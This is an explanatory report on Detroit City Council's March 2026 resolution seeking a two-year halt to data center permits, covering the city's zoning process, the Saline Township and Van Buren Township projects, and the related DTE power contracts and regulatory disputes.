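# Detroit City Council's March 2026 resolution seeking a two-year halt to data center permits

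## Data centers and who decides on them in Detroit

On March 17, 2026, the Detroit City Council voted 6-2 to urge Mayor Mary Sheffield to stop issuing data center permits for two years while the city studied the facilities' effects, BridgeDetroit reported. Sheffield had not adopted the moratorium by September 1, but Planet Detroit reported that her administration had in practice paused permits for new data centers while the City Planning Commission drafted rules for them. News searches through early December 2026 found no later update.

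### What a data center is

A data center is a building or campus that houses computer servers and the power and cooling equipment they need. *Resolution Urging Administration to Implement a Moratorium on Data Centers* (Whitaker, 2026), the draft text that went to the council, defines it as a "physical facility that houses computing infrastructure," a definition taken from Quest Technology Management, an information technology company. The definition sets no minimum size, so read literally, it covers a hospital's server room as well as a campus of several hundred acres.

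The draft lists five types of data center without explaining them. The industry uses the terms roughly as follows.

| Type | Who runs it, and for whom |
|--|--|
| Enterprise | One organization, for its own computing: a bank or a carmaker, for example |
| Co-location | A landlord that supplies space, power and cooling to several customers, who bring their own servers |
| Cloud | A company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google that owns the servers and rents out computing over the internet |
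| Edge | A small site close to its users, which shortens the delay in sending data back and forth |
| Hyperscale | A very large facility, often drawing hundreds of megawatts or more, usually for cloud services or AI |

The types overlap, since the first four describe ownership or location and the last describes size. A city may also depend on the smaller ones. Seattle City Council's *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework* includes a statement that co-location sites in Seattle process data for 911 call centers, hospitals, universities and cancer research. Detroit's draft covers "any" data center, so the halt would also apply to new sites of that kind.

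The draft also mentions the four tiers that the Uptime Institute, an industry body, uses to rate the reliability of data centers. A Tier I site has basic capacity and little backup, and a Tier II site adds spare components. Operators of a Tier III site can service any part of the power and cooling systems without shutting down the servers, and a Tier IV site keeps running through an unplanned failure. A zoning official can learn little from a site's tier about how much electricity or water it will use, because a hospital's small data center might need a higher tier than a huge AI campus.

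AI data centers need so much power because training a large AI model, or running one for millions of users, takes an enormous number of calculations done in parallel. The specialized processors that do this work can each draw from several hundred watts to more than a kilowatt, and operators pack dozens of them into one cabinet. A full cabinet can draw more than 100 kilowatts, compared with perhaps 10 for a cabinet in an ordinary data center.

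Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat. At such densities fans alone can't keep up, so operators often run liquid past the chips and then have to release the heat outdoors. Evaporating water is a cheap way to do this, but it uses up the water. Sealed systems with chillers or dry coolers save water but generally need more electricity. According to Environmental and Energy Study Institute figures that BridgeDetroit (2026) cited in July, a medium-sized data center can use up to 110 million gallons of water a year for cooling, about as much as 1,000 households, and a large one can use up to 5 million gallons a day. Both figures are the upper ends of ranges, and a site's actual use depends heavily on its cooling system.

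### Two measures of "hyperscale"

Newman (2026) noted in *Fact check* that data centers have sat in Michigan's office parks, university buildings and industrial parks for decades, mostly without attracting attention. Newer projects are larger. The Oracle complex under construction in Saline Township is a 1.4-gigawatt project, and one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) is about the demand of a large city.

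Counts of Michigan's existing data centers differ. Wayne Forward's *Data Centers FAQ* (2026) cites an industry directory with about 70 in the state, 30 of them in Metro Detroit, and describes most as smaller facilities. The council's draft resolution cites a University of Virginia economist's count of 35 statewide. Different definitions may explain much of the gap.

Detroit officials have defined "hyperscale" data centers in two ways. On March 5, 2026, planning staff showed the City Planning Commission slides titled *Data Center Regulation*, which defined them as data centers with at least 5,000 servers plus backup equipment and power, such as diesel generators. According to BridgeDetroit, the commission's director, Marcell Todd, used land area instead in July, saying that hyperscale facilities start at 250 acres and that Detroit cannot accommodate them.

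These two measures set very different thresholds. If an ordinary server draws about half a kilowatt, 5,000 of them need 2.5 megawatts before cooling and fit in one building. At 10 kilowatts each, 5,000 AI servers need 50 megawatts but still only a modest piece of land. The two Detroit sites mentioned as possible locations are 14.4 acres, on Shoemaker Street, and 38 acres, at the former Packard Plant. A 5,000-server building on Shoemaker Street would therefore be hyperscale under the March definition but far from it under the July one. Todd's point that the city has no room for hyperscale development is persuasive for a 250-acre campus, but it doesn't settle what Detroit should do about a 50-megawatt building on an old industrial lot.

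Small data centers already operate in the city. Todd told BridgeDetroit (2026) in July that the term could include switching sites and substations belonging to AT&T and DTE Energy, the region's electric utility, as well as the computer rooms of large companies. "What we don't have are these scale facilities (hyperscale)," he said. The city had no definitive list of existing sites then, and Todd said it would need to define the term before deciding what to count.

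### Who decides

Detroit has an elected mayor, who runs the city departments, and an elected council of nine, which passes the city's binding local laws, called ordinances. Seven members represent districts and two represent the whole city (Detroit City Planning Commission, 2023). The council generally sets the zoning rules, and the mayor's departments apply them to individual projects.

The Buildings, Safety Engineering, and Environmental Department, which issues building permits, matters most to a builder. It also administers and enforces the zoning code under City of Detroit's *Violations and Enforcement* article. The Planning and Development Department, also under the mayor, has a more advisory role in zoning cases. City of Detroit's *Proposed MKT* (2021), a draft zoning change, lists among that department's duties receiving notice of other agencies' hearings, attending many of them,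 and making recommendations. The March resolution asked both departments not to issue data center permits.

The City Planning Commission has a similar name but belongs to the council's side of government. Its nine members are unpaid Detroit residents whom the council appoints to three-year terms, according to the City of Detroit's web page *City Planning Commission*. It holds hearings on zoning changes and makes recommendations, which the council may adopt or reject. The commission usually meets on the first and third Thursdays of the month, and it held 21 meetings in the year covered by its *Fiscal Year 2024-2025 Annual Report* (2026).

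The commission's professional staff work in the Legislative Policy Division, the council's research and drafting office. Todd works there, as does Eric Fazzini, the planner who reported the permit pause in August. Fazzini was therefore describing the actions of the mayor's administration, which he did not work for.

The division drafts documents for individual council members on request. David Whitaker, its director, submitted the moratorium resolution because Council Member Scott Benson had asked for one. Four months later, Council Member Mary Waters asked for a resolution against using city water to cool data centers, and the division drafted *Resolution Opposing the Usage of Water Resources for Data Centers* (Whitaker, 2026). A draft shows that a member wants the council to consider something, but it has no official standing until the council votes.

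### From application to permit

A zoning ordinance divides a city into districts and lists what owners may do with land in each. According to the City of Detroit's *Zoning / Special Land Use FAQ*, one purpose of the city's ordinance is to regulate the "location, construction, reconstruction, alteration, and use" of buildings and land. A company that wants to put up an ordinary commercial building applies to the permitting department, whose staff check the proposed use against the tables in *Use Regulations*, an article of the city's code. For each use and district, the table has an R, a C or a blank, and what happens to the application depends largely on that entry.

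An R means the code allows the use by right. The project still has to meet the code's other requirements, including its dimensional and general development standards, but no official considers whether the building is good for the neighborhood. The permitting department reviews the plans, issues the building permit, and then inspects the work before people can occupy the building. Neither the council nor the planning commission votes on the use.

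A C means that the use is conditional, so the permitting department holds a public hearing, which Planning and Development staff attend, and then decides whether to approve the use. Appeals go to the Board of Zoning Appeals. For some industrial uses, the code also requires an Industrial Review Committee to report on noise, vibration, smoke, heat and similar effects. After approval, the company still needs a building permit.

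A blank means that the district does not allow the use, unless another part of the code expressly does. The owner can then ask for a rezoning, which is the usual next step and is handled by the council's side. Planning commission staff study the request, the commission holds a hearing and makes a recommendation, and the council decides. In April 2026, for example, a company called DABCO was asking to rezone part of a property on Wyoming Street from a local business and residential district to a general business one. DeBruhl (2026), in *The request of DABCO, Inc. to rezone a portion of the property*, recommended that the commission approve the request. If the council agrees to a rezoning, the owner returns to the permitting department and applies under the new district's rules.

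Rezoning changes the zoning map, while changing the rules requires a text amendment to the zoning ordinance. Under the code article City of Detroit's *Review and Decision-Making Bodies*, the planning commission can review amendments that others propose and can also initiate and prepare its own. The council then has to pass the change as an ordinance. The council did so in November 2025 with Detroit City Council's *Ordinance No. 2025-32* (2025), which opened vacant or underused institutional buildings in residential districts to homes, offices, shops and other uses that the code otherwise barred.

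Amending the zoning ordinance can take a long time. The planning commission voted on October 3, 2024, to recommend a broad package of zoning revisions. The report sending that package to the council, Detroit City Planning Commission's *Sixth General Text Amendment to the Zoning Ordinance* (2025), is dated August 29, 2025, nearly eleven months later, and the council had still not held its public hearing. An amendment on data centers alone would be narrower and might move faster, but the example gives some idea of why council members worried that an application might arrive before the rules were in place.

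### A use the code does not name

Detroit's zoning ordinance has no rules written for data centers. This point appears in the March 5 slides, and Todd repeated it to the council on the day of the vote: "Our zoning ordinance does not have any regulations for such facilities."

The code does not ban a use just because it does not list it. When someone applies for an unlisted use, the permitting department may make a "similar use interpretation." Staff first decide which of the code's broad use categories covers the proposal, then which specific use within that category applies. Several categories end with a catch-all, "all other," that can cover a new kind of use. The application then follows the rules for the use that staff have chosen.

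If the proposal fits none of the categories, the department treats it as a conditional use in the M4 and M5 districts, which are zones for heavier industry. The applicant can also ask for this treatment. Either way, the project would need a public hearing and the department's approval.

So the result for a data center would depend on how permitting staff classified it. If they matched it to a use the code allows by right in the district, the developer could proceed without a zoning hearing. If they matched it to a conditional use, or found no match, the public would get a hearing and the department could refuse the project. The council has no vote in any of these cases, which helps explain why it addressed its resolution to the mayor.

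Benson argued in July that "there is no protection against a well-financed and resourced data center developer." He is right that the city has no zoning standard that deals specifically with a data center's electricity demand, cooling water or backup generators, and its general zoning requirements were not written with thousands of servers in mind. But his claim goes too far if taken literally, because those general requirements would still apply and some routes include a hearing.

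The code's distinction between principal and accessory uses also affects who would be subject to a halt on permits. A principal use is the main use of a property, and an accessory use serves it, as a company's computer room serves the offices around it. If an added activity does not meet the definition of an accessory use, the code treats it as a second principal use with its own rules. This could apply to a manufacturer that built a server hall on its land and rented the capacity to outside customers. The pause that Fazzini described covers only new principal-use data centers, so it is narrower than the council's request, which made no exception for accessory ones.

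## The large data centers proposed in Michigan

By March 2026, companies had proposed data centers in at least 11 Michigan counties. The two largest projects with state-approved power contracts were both near Detroit, in DTE's service area. They were the OpenAI and Oracle complex in Saline Township, outside Ann Arbor, and Google's project in Van Buren Township, which, like Detroit, is in Wayne County.

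### Why proposals multiplied after 2024

In December 2024, Michigan enacted Public Acts 181 and 207, which exempt qualifying "enterprise" data centers from the state's 6% sales and use taxes on construction and equipment through at least 2050. The use tax applies to goods on which the buyer has not paid sales tax, such as some out-of-state purchases.

To qualify, a company must invest at least $250 million and create at least 30 jobs that meet wage requirements, according to the Detroit City Planning Commission's March slides. The laws also set environmental requirements and limit the other tax benefits a company can receive. The Michigan Strategic Fund, a state economic development body, certifies the projects.

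A company saves 6% in tax on exempt equipment, or $60 million on $1 billion of purchases. Servers go out of date within several years, so an operator that replaced all of them during the exemption would save about as much again. A company that spent only the minimum $250 million, all on purchases that would otherwise be taxed, would save $15 million, or $500,000 for each of the 30 required jobs. The state loses this money only if the company would have built in Michigan anyway, which is hard to know for any one project.

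It is also hard to say how much of the growth the exemptions caused. The planning staff's slides date the influx of proposals to the period after the laws passed. But Citizens Research Council of Michigan's *Data Centers in Michigan* (2026) notes that the laws passed just as technology companies were accelerating their spending on hyperscale data centers worldwide, largely for AI. State Senator Kevin Hertel, a lead sponsor, has said that more than 30 other states also have policies welcoming data centers. If so, Michigan's tax break may have mainly helped it catch up with other states. The slides also mention the state's cool climate and plentiful water, which predate the exemptions.

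### Saline Township

OpenAI, Oracle and the developer Related Digital announced their project on October 30, 2025. Planet Detroit (2025) described it as a $7 billion data center on 575 acres of farmland. Its contracted demand is 1,383 megawatts, usually rounded to 1.4 gigawatts. Earthjustice's *Michigan’s Public Service Commission Grapples with AI Data Center Load* (2026) compares that to nearly all the electricity Detroit consumes. The township board had refused to rezone the land in September 2025, but the developer and landowners sued, and the board settled, which let the project go ahead.

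DTE still needed the Michigan Public Service Commission to approve its contracts to supply the site. The commission regulates electricity rates and terms of service but has no authority over where a data center goes or how much water it uses.

DTE applied on October 31 and asked the commission to decide without a contested case, in which outside parties can file testimony and question the utility's evidence. The faster procedure is ex parte review, in which the commission and its staff examine the application themselves. Michigan law allows ex parte review when approval will not raise rates or the cost of service for other customers.

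The public response was unusually large. *MPSC Approves DTE's Application To Service Saline Data Center* (Mathews, 2025) reported more than 5,000 online comments and more than 800 people at a virtual hearing. The commission approved the contracts on December 18, seven weeks after DTE applied.

The contracts are stricter than DTE's usual terms for big customers. They run for at least 19 years, and the data center must pay for at least 80% of its contracted demand even if it uses less. If it closed early, it would owe up to ten years of those minimum payments. These terms matter because DTE may build equipment for a customer whose plans then change. That December, Oracle was already delaying some of its data centers for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028, Planet Detroit (2025) reported.

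The commission added conditions of its own, set out in Michigan Public Service Commission's *MPSC approves DTE Electric energy contracts for data center with conditions* (2025):

- DTE must bear any cost of serving the site that it cannot recover from Green Chile Ventures, the Oracle subsidiary that is its customer.
- If a power shortage ever forces DTE to cut off customers, it must reduce or interrupt the data center's supply before anyone else's.
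- DTE must show in later planning filings how much additional generation and renewable energy the site makes necessary.
- DTE had to apply within 90 days for a standard set of terms for very large customers.

DTE had 30 days to accept the conditions. Had it refused, it could have sought approval through a contested case instead.

The approval also covers 1,383 megawatts of battery storage, matching the data center's demand. Green Chile Ventures pays to develop the batteries over 15 years, while DTE owns and operates them. Any revenue the batteries earn in the wholesale power market goes to Green Chile Ventures. The commission approved the first 332 megawatts on March 27, 2026. Batteries can help during peak demand but do not generate electricity. A lawyer at the Environmental Law & Policy Center asked whether clean energy or fossil fuels would charge them.

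#### The missing hearing

Opponents objected to the procedure as much as to the contracts. The commission could skip a contested case only if other customers' costs would not rise, but opponents wanted a contested case to test whether those costs would rise. Commissioner Katherine Peretick said that commissioners and staff had seen the unredacted contracts and were satisfied. The public had only redacted versions. In ELPC's *Michigan Regulators Conditionally Approve DTE’s Saline Township Data Center Power Plan*, four clean energy groups objected that a staff evaluation had replaced "meaningful public review."

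The commission had approved special contracts for Ford, Fiat Chrysler and the University of Michigan in recent years, but these are weak precedents for a project of this size. In December 2024 the commission's chair, Dan Scripps, had predicted data centers that were "multiples of the largest single installation in the state."

Official accounts of the benefit to other customers also differ. The commission's announcement gives DTE's estimate as about $300 million, with no time period. Michigan Public's *Michigan regulators approve Saline Twp data center request with conditions* quotes Peretick as saying $300 million per year. Over a 19-year contract, that would total $5.7 billion. A contested case would have let outside experts check the figure and its assumptions.

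Attorney General Dana Nessel and others asked the commission to rehear the case. The commission refused on March 27, finding that they lacked standing and had not identified an error, new evidence or any other ground for a rehearing. Nessel's office complained that the commission had repeatedly denied its requests to review the redacted contracts and verify DTE's claims (Michigan Department of Attorney General, 2026). Earthjustice, which represents the Sierra Club, took the case to the Michigan Court of Appeals on April 16 and filed its first brief on August 6. Searches through early December 2026 found no ruling.

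The project has continued in the meantime. Early construction began in 2025, and the township board later approved a property tax abatement. In August 2026, a resident and her attorney objected to the abatement before the State Tax Commission, arguing that the township had skipped required steps, according to Michigan Advance's *In bid to stop Saline Data Center tax break, an attorney argues* (2026).

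### Van Buren Township

Google's project had a longer local history, though for most of it residents did not know Google was involved. The developer, Panattoni, introduced "Project Cannoli" to the township in 2024, according to Michigan Public's *What to know about a proposed data center in Wayne County* (2026). Panattoni described its client only as a Fortune 50 company. According to WEMU's *Van Buren Township officials say proposed data center's future likely out of* (2025), residents lined up to oppose the plan at a township board meeting on December 16, 2025, but officials said the decision was probably out of their hands.

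One reason was that most of the site was already in a light industrial district that allows "high tech, data processing, and computer centers," according to CBS News' *Google confirmed as company behind Van Buren Township data center plan*. The developer needed no rezoning, and its lawyer said the planning commission was legally obligated to approve the project. The commission voted 5-1 on February 11, 2026, to give the site plan preliminary approval. Van Buren Township's problem was therefore somewhat different from Detroit's, because the township's code did name data processing, but in terms broad enough to allow a 1-gigawatt campus.

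Google, which also looked at the former Packard Plant in Detroit, confirmed its interest in the township on March 17, the day of the Detroit council's vote. Planet Detroit reported that the data center would occupy 282 acres and use roughly 1 gigawatt of electricity. The township estimated that the data center would use 2 million to 3.6 million gallons of water a day. At the household rate implied by the Environmental and Energy Study Institute's figures, that is about as much water as 6,600 to 12,000 homes use.

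DTE filed the power contracts that same day, this time as a contested case. Nessel said Google had "obviously learned a lesson" from Saline Township. DTE planned to serve the site with 1.6 gigawatts of renewable energy and 450 megawatts of storage, and to reduce the site's load on days of high demand. It estimated the benefit to existing customers at nearly $1.7 billion. Google also promised a $10 million fund for home weatherization and other ways to make energy more affordable.

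State environmental regulators issued the project's wetland permits in August, and the Public Service Commission unanimously approved its power contracts on October 1. By then Wayne County's executive, Warren Evans, had vetoed a tax incentive for the project, but county commissioners overrode him and approved it along with a community benefits package, according to *Wayne County commissioners override veto to approve Google data center tax incentives* (Kast and Oldani, 2026). The township planning commission approved the final site plan on October 14, again by 5-1. This was the last major permitting hurdle, according to *Township vote paves way for Michigan’s second hyperscale data center* (House, 2026).

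*Michigan regulators OK DTE contracts for Google data center* (Allnutt, 2026) shows that the contract terms resemble those for Saline Township. The table compares both with DTE's general terms for new customers with peak demand of at least 1 megawatt.

| Term | General terms | Saline Township | Van Buren Township |
|--|--|--|--|
| Length | 5 years | At least 19 years | 20 years |
| Minimum share of contracted demand billed | 50–60% | 80% | 80% |
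| Protection if the customer leaves early | No explicit termination payment | Up to 10 years of minimum payments | 15-year payment guarantee |

At the end of October, Nessel also asked the commission to rehear the Google decision, which had followed a contested case. Her petition focuses on how DTE will measure whether other customers are subsidizing the data center. DTE proposed adding up costs and benefits over the full 20 years, and the commission agreed. According to a statement from her office in The Alpena News' *Nessel challenges MPSC approval of DTE's Google data center contracts* (2026), the commission concedes that other customers will subsidize the site from 2035 to 2038.

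Both sides can be right about the same contract. Suppose, as an invented example, that other customers gain $50 million a year for 16 years and lose $100 million a year for four. They come out $400 million ahead over the whole contract, so DTE can say that they benefit. But in each of the four losing years they pay more than they would have without the data center, and a family that moves away after those years may never get the money back.

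It is reasonable to judge a long-lived investment over its full life, but the later benefits are forecasts, and Nessel argues that the method makes the costs hard to challenge until the contract ends. Annual tracking would address much of this if Google or DTE had to cover any shortfall. Her petition asks for better tracking and stronger financial backstops.

Google expects to start drawing power in late 2027, and in its March filing DTE expected the site to reach full load by December 2028. That schedule may now be in doubt. *Data center news* (Blitchok, 2026) reported that Wayne County had halted work at the site by November 30. The halt does not by itself cancel the site plan approval or the power contracts.

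### Howell Township and other proposals

Stantec Consulting Michigan and Randee planned a data center on 1,077 acres of mostly agricultural land in Howell Township, roughly 54 miles from Detroit. Detroit's planning staff identified it as a Meta project. The developers withdrew their application in late 2025, after the township adopted a moratorium. A Stantec spokesperson declined to tell Planet Detroit (2025) whether the company would return when the moratorium ended, so the withdrawal may not have been final.

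Verrus proposed a 1.8-million-square-foot complex in Lyon Township, in Oakland County, and Microsoft was expanding in Kent County, on the other side of the state. Detroit's planning staff wrote that the Saline and Howell proposals, among others, had "put local governments on notice," and many adopted moratoriums.

### How much demand DTE expects

The Saline and Van Buren contracts together commit DTE to serving about 2.4 gigawatts of new demand, equal to nearly a quarter of the 10.1 gigawatts it delivered to customers at its 2022 peak. The two customers' share of annual electricity use could be larger, because data centers run day and night while most other customers' use rises and falls.

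Earthjustice wrote in 2026 that DTE might sign another data center contract by the end of the year. Searches through early December 2026 found no current total for the demand DTE expects beyond the two approved contracts. DTE's next long-term resource plan, which Earthjustice expected it to file in September, is supposed to cover the projected load and the power plants needed to serve it.

DTE has also applied for the standard terms that the commission ordered in the Saline case. The terms would apply to future customers that request more than 100 megawatts. A 50-megawatt data center in Detroit would fall below that threshold, so any protections the commission adopts for larger sites would not cover it.

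### The arguments for and against

Supporters point first to construction work and tax revenue. Van Buren Township's supervisor, Kevin McNamara, said Google's project would boost the tax base that pays for schools and public safety "without placing a heavier burden on residents." The Citizens Research Council, a nonpartisan policy group, found that a host community may gain substantially from property taxes or a community benefits agreement. But it called the economic benefits for the state as a whole modest and concentrated in the construction phase, and concluded that attracting data centers is not an effective approach to long-term development.

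The tax argument also depends on how much revenue governments give up. The state forgoes sales and use tax on qualifying projects, Saline Township has approved a property tax abatement, and Wayne County has approved incentives for Google. A project can still leave a township better off, especially if the land was farmland that brought in little tax. But the total investment is a poor guide to how much tax a local government will collect.

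DTE argues that a new customer can hold down rates by helping to pay for the existing grid. Much of a utility's cost is fixed, because it has to maintain its poles, wires and power plants however much electricity it sells. If a data center pays its share of these costs and also covers the cost of any new equipment it requires, everyone else's share can fall. Critics doubt that regulators can separate those costs cleanly. Will Kenworthy of Vote Solar, one of the four groups that criticized the Saline approval, said that the order "falls short of assuring that cost won't be shifted onto other customers" and left the most important questions to later cases.

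The requirement that DTE absorb unrecovered costs protects customers more than a forecast of benefits does. Some opponents still suspect that DTE would recover the money through an ordinary rate increase. Its ability to do so would depend on how closely the commission examined its future requests. This matters to Detroit households even if no large data center opens in the city, because they are DTE customers too.

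The Citizens Research Council is more optimistic about environmental harm than many residents. It judged that Michigan's water resources and power grid appear able to support substantial data center development under current policies, and that critics often overstate the negative effects. One of its board members comes from DTE, and its board chair comes from Consumers Energy, another large Michigan utility. These ties could bias its judgment, though it is also skeptical about the economic benefits of data centers. Its finding is statewide, so it doesn't show whether a particular water system can supply 3.6 million gallons a day. The research council considered noise the most worrying local effect, and thought that local permitting agencies could control it if they paid it particular attention. Neighbors of the Google site were already complaining of construction noise and dust in October.

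The record most clearly supports the objection to secrecy. Detroit's planning staff listed concerns in Michigan that included local officials' nondisclosure agreements and utilities forecasting new data centers before telling the public or local officials about them. In Van Buren Township, the planning commission held its preliminary vote a month before the public learned that the project was Google's. In Saline Township, the public could not read the full power contracts even after the state approved them. By November 2026, an Oracle co-chief executive had conceded that the technology industry had mishandled how it engaged with communities over data centers.

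## How the resolution was written and passed, February to March 2026

When the council voted on March 17, the city already had a proposal from a company, which officials had not named publicly, to build a data center on 14.4 acres of city-owned land on Shoemaker Street, on the east side. The draft resolution does not mention the site, but Council Member Latisha Johnson, whose district includes it, raised the proposal when the council took up the moratorium.

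### The Shoemaker Street site

The company was responding to a request for proposals, in which a city invites developers to submit plans for a property and then scores them. The city published the request, the Detroit Housing & Revitalization Department's *Shoemaker Development Site* (2025), on October 27, 2025, when Sheffield's predecessor, Mike Duggan, was still mayor. Bids were due December 5, and the city expected to choose a winner by the end of the month.

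The site is north of Stellantis's Jeep plant and next to a railway, with homes along its western edge. From about 1921 it held businesses including lead foundries, machine shops and a coal yard. The city demolished the last buildings in 2024 and removed mounds of contaminated soil. Planet Detroit reported in April 2026 that federal regulators had flagged the property for heavy metals and other toxic chemicals.

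The request did not mention data centers. The city preferred uses such as light manufacturing, laboratories, research centers and corporate headquarters, but it was open to others, and it especially wanted investment in six sectors, including "Technology, AI, and Robotics". The request also listed uses that the sale agreement would prohibit, such as scrap metal businesses, pawn shops and churches, but not data centers. A data center company therefore had good reason to think the city would consider its bid.

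The scoring system was not designed with data centers in mind. The developer's finances counted for 30% of the score, economic impact for 25%, the team's experience for 20%, and site design and neighborhood impact for 15%. Sustainability, which included energy use, and the price offered for the land counted for 5% each. A data center that scored zero on sustainability would have lost only 5 points out of 100, and could have made up for them under economic impact, where the city counted capital investment as well as jobs.

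Bidders had to state how much electricity they needed, because the site had no active power connection and DTE was still assessing how much it could supply. The company's answer is not public, but a rough estimate is possible. The larger of the two sample site plans that the city gave bidders has a building of about 181,000 square feet. At 150 watts per square foot, a fairly ordinary density for a data center, it would draw about 27 megawatts. That is about 2 percent of Saline Township's 1,383 megawatts, but very large for a single building in a city neighborhood.

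The city had told bidders that it would not publish their proposals, so residents learned about the data center only piece by piece. BridgeDetroit reported that Johnson said the data center was among the projects pitched for the Shoemaker site. Axios' *City Chatter* reported that she was concerned about a data center proposed in District 4 but did not say where. A week after the vote, Shaykhet (2026) confirmed in *Data center proposed for 14.4 acres on Detroit's east side* that the bids included an AI data center but could not learn which company was behind it. DTE said little because it did not yet have details.

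Damian Carlisle, a Detroiter whom Shaykhet interviewed, supported the moratorium and suggested apartments for the land instead. In April more than two dozen residents, some of whom lived near the site, attended a town hall on data centers held by the Eastside Community Network, a local nonprofit. "We are in an urgent situation," said Rose Jones, secretary of the District 4 Community Advisory Council.

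Erin Stanley, a policy analyst in Johnson's office, told Planet Detroit in July that the proposal was no longer under consideration. The outlet did not report who had dropped it, when, or why. The resolution may have discouraged the company, but other possible reasons include the missing power connection, the contaminated soil or a better offer elsewhere.

The city could stop this project without a moratorium because it owned the land and had reserved the right to reject every bid. The site is also in an M4 industrial district, where a use that fits none of the zoning code's categories needs a public hearing. A moratorium would matter more on private land, where the city has no sale to refuse and permitting staff might decide that the code allows a data center by right.

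### From the February meeting to the draft

City officials were discussing a moratorium before Scott Benson's resolution reached the council. In February, the Buildings, Safety Engineering, and Environmental Department called a meeting of several city departments about data centers. Marcell Todd, the planning commission's director, told the council that the meeting led to a recommendation to seek a moratorium, so that the city could "do necessary research and advance any changes to the zoning code." BridgeDetroit's account does not identify who made the recommendation. But the department that called the meeting answers to the mayor, so the council's request probably did not surprise her administration.

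Nearby communities were also pausing data center projects. On March 2, Lyon Township's board adopted a six-month moratorium after nearly three hours of public comment (Rajkovic, 2026, *Lyon Twp Board Enacts Six-Month Moratorium on New Data Center Projects*). Ypsilanti's council approved a pause the next day.

The planning commission took up the subject on March 5. Detroit City Planning Commission's *City Planning Commission Meeting Agenda* (2026) schedules a 30-minute discussion for 7 p.m., with city planner Eric Fazzini presenting and no public hearing. His slides list eight Michigan communities that had passed moratoriums, including Pontiac, Sterling Heights and Dearborn Heights. According to the slides, many communities with moratoriums were using the time to study their own rules.

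The slides also cover two proposals in the state legislature. One would have repealed the tax exemptions for data centers. The other, from Representative Wortz, would have halted data center construction across Michigan until April 1, 2027. Planning staff thought both were "unlikely to be approved." If they were right, Detroit could not count on a statewide halt to give it time to write rules.

Todd later told the council that the commission had supported a request "concurrent" with Benson's. He said the current zoning laws did not adequately protect public health, safety and welfare.

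By March 6, the date on the draft that Whitaker sent to the council, Benson had asked the Legislative Policy Division for a resolution. Axios' *City Chatter* reported on March 11 that Benson had sent a memo requesting it. According to Axios, he wanted the city to study best practices on water consumption, noise pollution and economic impact. The draft also includes grid stability, which Axios may have left out.

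The division appears to have finished the text quickly. The draft, dated March 6, quotes a USA Today article from the day before and refers to the "exasperation of environmental risk," presumably meaning "exacerbation." The council voted on March 17.

### What the draft says

The draft has eight "whereas" clauses, which give the council's reasons, and two "resolved" clauses, which contain its requests.

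The draft's reasons begin with the council's duty to protect "the public peace, health and safety." The second clause refers to "legitimate concerns" about how much energy and other resources data centers use. After two clauses on definitions and types, the draft reports that developers or officials canceled 25 data center projects in the United States in 2025, compared with eight in 2023 and 2024 combined, and that communities in 14 states had adopted moratoriums. The next clause counts existing data centers and notes that Michigan had the fewest of any state in the Great Lakes region.

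These figures are weak evidence for a pause in Detroit. The cancellations show that data centers had become controversial or hard to build, but not how one affects its city. Michigan's low count, if anything, suggests that the state had less experience with the industry than its neighbors. The draft gives no figure for a data center's electricity or water use and discusses no Michigan project by name.

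The last two reasons are more persuasive, because they depend only on what Detroit did not yet know. The seventh clause states that the city should understand the types of data centers, their energy use, and their effects on public health, infrastructure and the environment "prior to their development." The eighth calls for a "comprehensive study" of best practices and for two years in which to obtain it and write regulations. The draft lists four subjects for the study without explaining them. The natural readings are:

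- **Grid stability:** whether the electric system can serve a large new customer without overloading equipment or causing outages.
- **Water consumption:** how much water data centers would take, mainly for cooling.
- **Noise pollution:** the sound of cooling equipment, which runs day and night, and of backup generators.
- **Economic impact versus land use:** whether the jobs and tax revenue justify giving up land that could hold something else.

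The list leaves out some concerns that council members raised on March 17. It includes grid stability, which is about whether the power stays on, but not what residents pay for power, which also worried members. Exhaust from diesel generators does not fit easily under any of the four subjects, and public health appears in the seventh clause but not in the list. A thorough researcher could cover all of this anyway, but one who kept strictly to the list could leave it out.

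In the first "resolved" clause, the council asks Sheffield to halt development of "any Data Centers" in Detroit for two years while the study takes place. In the second, it calls on the mayor's office and the relevant departments to "refrain from issuing any new data center permits" during those two years. Neither clause changes the zoning code.

The two clauses differ slightly in scope. The first covers development, which can include buying land, seeking a rezoning and planning a building, all of which come before a building permit. The second covers only permits. It does not define a "data center permit," and the zoning code has no such category. If an existing data center applied to replace its generators, or a hospital applied to enlarge its server room, permitting staff would have to guess whether the council meant the halt to apply.

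A size threshold would have resolved many of these cases, but the draft does not limit the request to data centers above a certain electricity demand. It also does not exempt hospitals, emergency services or computer rooms that serve another business on the same site. Benson may have wanted this broad scope, since he told reporters that he wanted rules for data centers "in any iteration." But the public controversy was mostly about hyperscale projects, and a pause on all data centers could also delay small facilities that nobody had complained about.

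The draft also gives no start date for the two-year pause. It could run from the council's vote, from the day the mayor received the resolution, or from the day she enacted a moratorium. It would end in March 2028 if counted from the vote. The text does not provide for ending the pause early if the city finished its rules, or for extending it if the work ran late.

The study has no named author, budget or deadline, which is probably the resolution's most serious omission because the study was the main reason for asking for two years. The city could use its own staff, hire engineers and economists, or rely on research from elsewhere, options that differ greatly in cost and quality. David Whitaker, whose division drafted the resolution, told Planet Detroit later in the year that the division lacked the expertise to analyze data centers' financial effects in detail.

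Some of these gaps are normal in a request to the mayor, whose lawyers could have supplied definitions, dates and exemptions in whatever she issued. But a more precise text would have made it easier for her to adopt the moratorium and for the public to tell whether she had done what the council asked.

The council seems to have passed the draft with little or no change. BridgeDetroit's account of the approved resolution matches the draft on the two-year period, the two departments and all the study subjects, and quotes several of the same phrases. A small amendment could still have gone unreported.

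### The debate and vote on March 17

Benson, who said he was "neither pro nor con," presented the resolution as a way to prepare for data centers. He wanted the city to decide on "rules of the road" in public before it had to respond to a developer. According to Michigan Public's *Detroit City Council asks mayor to consider data center moratorium* (2026), he argued that communities without regulations can end up with little power over a company that is "not the best citizen."

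After the meeting, he told BridgeDetroit that the city should know where data centers are and give residents a say. He did not want officials to have to say yes or no to a project, "or guess," before the city had regulations.

Johnson joined Benson in moving the resolution. She said there were "a lot of question marks" around data centers and that the city should work through them first. "It's not necessarily saying 'let's not do this,'" she said.

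Denzel McCampbell of District 7 was more critical of the industry. He said that some data centers were "not beneficial to communities," and he did not want to raise costs for residents, many of whom were already struggling to pay for utilities. He explicitly supported the full two years. Gabriela Santiago-Romero of District 6 also considered the moratorium justified. She, Johnson and McCampbell questioned how many long-term jobs data centers create, how they affect the environment and how much a city gains from them economically. Other supporters' concerns included residents' opposition to data centers in their neighborhoods.

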